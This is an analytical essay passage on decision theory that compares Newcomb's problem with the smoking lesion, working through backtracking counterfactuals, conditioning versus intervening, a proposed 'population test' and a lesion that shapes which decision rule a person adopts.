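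The commenter added that if every smoker died, people would eventually all stop smoking, yet the number of deaths couldn't fall. So either nobody can persuade the people whose dials point to A, and trying is pointless, or somebody can, and those people will abstain and die anyway.

The author accepted that nobody can persuade those people, and replied that anyone who does give up smoking must have had a dial pointing to B all along. Anyone who persuaded a person with the other setting would be like a "Super-Omega", who arrives after Omega (the forum's name for the predictor) has left and reverses people's decisions in a way Omega couldn't foresee. A two-boxer whom Super-Omega turned into a one-boxer would find an empty box. The author agreed that such persuasion saves nobody, but the story contains no such persuader.

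The author also denied that the share of deaths must stay the same forever. If 10% of living people have dials pointing to A, those dials will never move, but people born later may have dials that point to A more or less often. If campaigners one day persuade everybody, that will mean that everybody's dial points to B. Perhaps the aliens are beaming in the settings and anti-smoking campaigners are cooperating with them.

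This reply shows that smoking and deaths could fall together, but not that a campaign would be responsible. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have dials pointing to A in this generation and 500 in the next. Smoking and deaths would both halve, but the same 500 people would have smoked and died even if there had been no campaign. The campaign could save lives only if the aliens set the dials according to what people were going to do, and then the case would involve a forecaster.

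The author also argued that the share of real people who will die of cancer is fixed in the same sense, because everyone who is going to die of it is going to die of it. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many would die of it if people behaved differently. Real cigarettes cause cancer, so fewer people would die of it if fewer smoked.

The author had a stronger reply when the commenter called a box that controls people's choices infallibly "basically a logical impossibility". The author asked at what correlation between dial and choice the impossibility begins, whether at 51%, 99% or perhaps 87.636783%. A box that influences people a little is clearly possible, and no contradiction appears as its influence grows. But the box can't keep its perfect record if someone persuades everyone to abstain and the dials stay where they are.

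The real disagreement was about whether people can change their own dispositions. The commenter granted that taking one box doesn't influence what the box contains, but argued that being the kind of person who takes one box does, and that anyone can become that kind of person now, before meeting a predictor. The author answered that someone who isn't disposed to accept this reasoning can no more make herself accept it than she can turn her own dial, since her disposition and her dial setting are both facts about what she is like. The author also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on a similar case about Calvinists, who believe that God settled in advance who will be saved. Alexander said he would choose to be virtuous if every virtuous Calvinist in history had gone to heaven and every sinful one had been damned.

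### Two meanings of "if everyone abstained"

The commenter imagined someone stopping all the smokers while their dials stayed the same, whereas the author imagined a world where everyone abstains because all the dials point to B. "If everyone abstained" could mean either, and the number of cancer cases in the original population of 10,000 depends heavily on which.

| How everyone comes to abstain | People with the lesion | Cancer cases |
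|---|---|---|
| Someone makes them abstain, whatever their arteries are like | 2,000 | 2,060 |
| The lesion settles people's policies, and nobody has it | 0 | 100 |

Abstaining leaves the number of cases unchanged on the first reading, while on the second there are 1,960 fewer. The population test uses the first reading, but Alexander's remark about the Calvinists makes sense only on something like the second.

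The standard version of the smoking lesion falls in between, because 10% of people with the lesion abstain and 10% of people without it smoke. Suppose that each person has an independent 20% chance of having the lesion, and that by an extraordinary coincidence all 10,000 people abstain of their own accord. About 270 of them would then have the lesion, and about 365 would get cancer. Universal abstention is strong evidence that the lesion is rare, but it doesn't prove that nobody has it.

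### Backtracking

"If everyone had abstained, nobody would have had the lesion" is a backtracking counterfactual, a statement that the past would have been different if the present were different. David Lewis gave an example in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still so furious that he would refuse if Jim asked him for help today. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so one could argue instead that if he asked today, there would have been no quarrel yesterday and Jack would help him. Lewis thought people speak in this second way only in special contexts, and that they ordinarily keep the past as it was and ask what would follow.

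Terry Horgan defended one-boxing with the second way of speaking in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). On this reading, if a person took both boxes, a predictor who is almost always right would have expected it and left the opaque box empty. Horgan's proposal is about which imaginary situations a person should compare when deciding, and it doesn't require the choice to change the past. Neal notes that Nozick explicitly set aside influence backwards in time when he introduced the problem.

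The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, thinks Horgan's reading makes Newcomb's problem a better-framed decision problem, but one that could never arise in the real world. A more pressing difficulty for someone who wants to take one box and smoke is that she needs a reason to backtrack about the prediction but not about the lesion. If she backtracks in both problems, she takes one box and abstains, since abstainers would have had healthy arteries, and if she backtracks in neither, she takes both boxes and smokes.

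The population test lets her avoid this because it doesn't use backtracking. The lesions are already there when the lecturer changes people's policies, but the predictor examines people and fills the boxes afterwards. A woman already in front of the boxes does have to backtrack, though, if she reasons that her box would have been full if she had been about to take it alone.

### Conditioning and intervening

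The two readings of universal abstention correspond to conditioning on a policy and intervening on it. Let *C* be getting cancer, *P* a person's policy and *L* whether she has the lesion. Since smoking has no effect on health, her chance of cancer depends only on *L*, and the two calculations differ in how they weight it:

- Conditioning: P(*C* | *P* = abstain) = Σ P(*C* | *L*) P(*L* | *P* = abstain)
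- Intervening: P(*C* | do(*P* = abstain)) = Σ P(*C* | *L*) P(*L*)

If the lesion determines everyone's policy, an abstainer certainly doesn't have it, and the first calculation gives 1%. The second leaves out what her policy indicates about her arteries and gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.6%. In Newcomb's problem, both calculations give a one-boxer a 99% chance of a full box.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that this difference explains the dispute between CDT and EDT. On their account, both sides can agree that people should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about whether a decision is an intervention. A causal theorist calculates as though her decision came from outside the usual causes of such acts, while an evidential theorist treats it as a result of those causes.

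If they are right, a lesion that determines people's policies is awkward for anyone who wants to smoke. In the story, her decision results from the lesion or its absence, so treating it as an outside intervention in her calculations seems to require disbelieving the story. She could reply that she can calculate this way without believing that she is intervening. Nobody can move the moon, but an astronomer can still work out what would happen to the tides if someone did. Likewise, she can ask what abstaining would do for her health even if the state of her arteries already determines whether she will abstain.

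The reply shows that her question makes sense, but not that the answer should guide her choice, which the evidential theorist disputes. Another commenter on *Alien Implant* thought each side makes a typical mistake. Causal reasoners assume that their choice can't be predicted from the past, and people who reason from frequencies are distracted by options that would put them in a fortunate group without helping them.

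### Is the test circular?

The population test was meant to justify treating the predictor and the lesion differently. But it gives different verdicts only because the lecturer's visit changes the prediction and leaves the lesion alone. By making other assumptions about what changes along with people's policies, one can get any of the four combinations of answers:

| | The prediction stays as it was | The prediction changes with the policy |
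|---|---|---|
| The lesion stays as it was | Two-box and smoke | One-box and smoke |
| The lesion changes with the policy | Two-box and abstain | One-box and abstain |

A critic can therefore call the test circular. Someone who already thinks the prediction would differ and the lesion would not will choose the top right-hand cell, so the test will reproduce the difference she assumed.

The forum post *Counterfactuals* asks why that cell seems natural. To make the problems as alike as possible, it supposes that the predictor is perfect and that the lesion is perfectly correlated with both smoking and cancer. The lesion lies outside the core of the brain and influences it through hormones. If we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, we keep the link between her decision and its cause, and readily suppose that she would have had a two-boxer's brain and so an empty box. If we imagine a non-smoker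 smoking, we cut that link and don't suppose that she would have had the lesion.

One possible explanation is that the lesion is further from the decision, because it acts through the brain. The post puts more weight on how tightly each cause is linked to its effect. It is hard to imagine a brain reaching one decision while the person makes another, unless we add something like a chip that overrides the brain, and that hardly seems like the same problem. But we can easily imagine that the hormones never arrive, which would contradict the description of the lesion without being physically inconsistent.

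The post then suggests why we still accept this as the smoking lesion. Each part of a thought experiment has a purpose. A brain is there to make decisions and a predictor to predict them, so if either stops doing its job, it no longer feels like the same problem. The lesion is there both to influence behaviour and to cause cancer, so it can stop influencing behaviour and still serve a purpose, which is why the problem doesn't seem to have changed. On this view, which counterfactuals count depends partly on physical facts and partly on conventions about when we are still discussing the same problem.

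This may well describe how people think, but it only weakly justifies the test. If the lesion had no influence on smoking, smoking and cancer would not be correlated, and the problem would lose the feature that made it puzzling. It is also unclear why conventions about what counts as the same problem should affect whether a person has reason to smoke.

The suggestion also seems to give the wrong result when the predictor reads a gene. If we imagined cutting the link between the gene and people's choices, she would no longer be predicting anything, so the problem would feel broken. To keep the problem intact, we would have to imagine the gene changing along with the choice, which favours one-boxing. But the population test favours two-boxing in this case, because a lecture doesn't change anyone's genes.

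### The causal answer

A better answer to the charge of circularity is that the test follows the same rule in both problems. It changes people's policies, along with whatever those policies cause, and leaves everything else as it was. The test therefore changes the predictions in Newcomb's problem, because a policy that a person adopts early enough causes the prediction, but it leaves the lesions as they were, because no policy causes a lesion, however early the person adopts it.

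The population test can favour abstaining from smoking and taking both boxes, so it has content beyond the answers its users wanted. It favours abstaining when, as in the earlier example, a being implants lesions in people it expects to smoke. It favours two-boxing if we make the opposite change to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a being tosses a coin for each of 10,000 people, fills 5,000 boxes accordingly, and puts a device in each person's brain. The devices make 99% of the people with full boxes take one box, and 99% of the people with empty boxes take both. One-boxers find a full box 99% of the time, as they do with the usual predictor. But if someone overrode the devices and gave everyone the same policy, 5,000 boxes would be full whatever the policy was. One-boxing would then be worth $500,000 on average, and two-boxing $501,000.

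| | The policy influences the hidden fact | The hidden fact influences the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A full or empty box | Usual predictor: one-box | Being with the devices: two-box |
| A diseased or healthy artery | Being that implants lesions: abstain | Usual lesion: smoke |

The verdict depends on which way the influence runs, not on whether the story is about money or cancer. So the test isn't circular for someone who can find out the direction of influence without using it. For the lesion, she could assign some people to abstain from smoking and then check their arteries for the lesion. For the predictor, she could change some people's policies before the predictor examines them and then count the full boxes.

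The causal answer gives a reason to hold the lesion fixed when we ask what a policy brings about, but it doesn't show that a person should choose by asking that question. An evidential theorist can accept everything in the table and still abstain from smoking, and a causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The reply in the implant exchange about what people can change also remains unanswered. A person's policy has causes, such as her temperament and the arguments she happens to have read. To suppose that she had a different policy, we have to suppose either that those causes were different or that they failed to have their usual effect. The same is true of a smoker whose lesion settled her policy. The direction of influence explains why the box's contents would change and the artery would not, but it doesn't make a person any more able to change her policy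 than her dial.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether it makes sense to give advice in such a case. According to Neal, J. L. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what someone in a Newcomb situation should do if her earlier character determines her choice, though he held this less firmly if her character only influences it. Neal requires only that participants be free in the ordinary sense, which they can be even if something determines what they do. If that is enough freedom for Newcomb's problem, it should be enough for a smoker too, provided that the lesion works through her deliberation rather than moving her hand directly.

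### A lesion that affects the decision rule

So far the lesion has made people smokers without affecting how they reason about smoking. It could instead affect which decision theory they find convincing. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it follow CDT, and that everyone else follows EDT. If CDT followers smoke and EDT followers abstain, there are 2,600 smokers and 68.8% of them get cancer, the same as the standard figures.

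But this arrangement wouldn't last if people knew which theory they followed. A woman who knows she follows EDT already has evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 3.65% whether or not she smokes, because only her theory is evidence about the lesion. Smoking is worth $964,500 to her and abstaining $963,500, so even by EDT's method she should smoke.

The difficulty returns for someone who hasn't yet decided between the theories. Becoming convinced by CDT would be a sign that she has the lesion, and becoming convinced by EDT would be a sign that she doesn't. EDT implies that she should try to find EDT convincing, as long as she expects to abstain from smoking once she has adopted it.

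The causal argument for smoking still applies, because her arteries are the same whichever rule she adopts. In discussing Newcomb's problem, Neal quotes Lewis's requirement that a person calculate an act's utility from her beliefs about the world before taking the act into account. By that standard, a woman who hasn't yet settled on a rule puts her chance of cancer at 20.6% whatever she does, so she should smoke. The population test also favours smoking, because converting everyone to EDT or to CDT would leave the number of cancer cases at 2,060.

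Functional decision theory (FDT) seems to give the same advice. The lesion now influences which decision function a person uses, but it still doesn't compute or model that function, so there is no subjunctive dependence. Followers of FDT might still find the case uncomfortable. If the lesion made people more likely to accept FDT, then finding the theory persuasive would be evidence of having the lesion, although giving up the theory for that reason wouldn't improve anyone's health.

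In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells denied that a common cause could affect a rational person's choice of rule. He thought it could influence what she does only through her beliefs and desires. It might make her want a cigarette, but she would weigh that desire by the same rule as any other rational person. If he is right, a lesion that affects the decision rule is a problem only for people who are not fully rational.

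The denial is plausible for an ideal reasoner but less helpful to an actual one. Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem, and neither side is likely to have simply failed to think. If there is only one rational rule, many careful people must be following the wrong one, and something must have inclined them towards it. Eells could answer that those people are not fully rational. But a woman who is still weighing CDT against EDT can't be sure that she isn't one of them, so for all she knows, her conclusion will be a symptom of the lesion.
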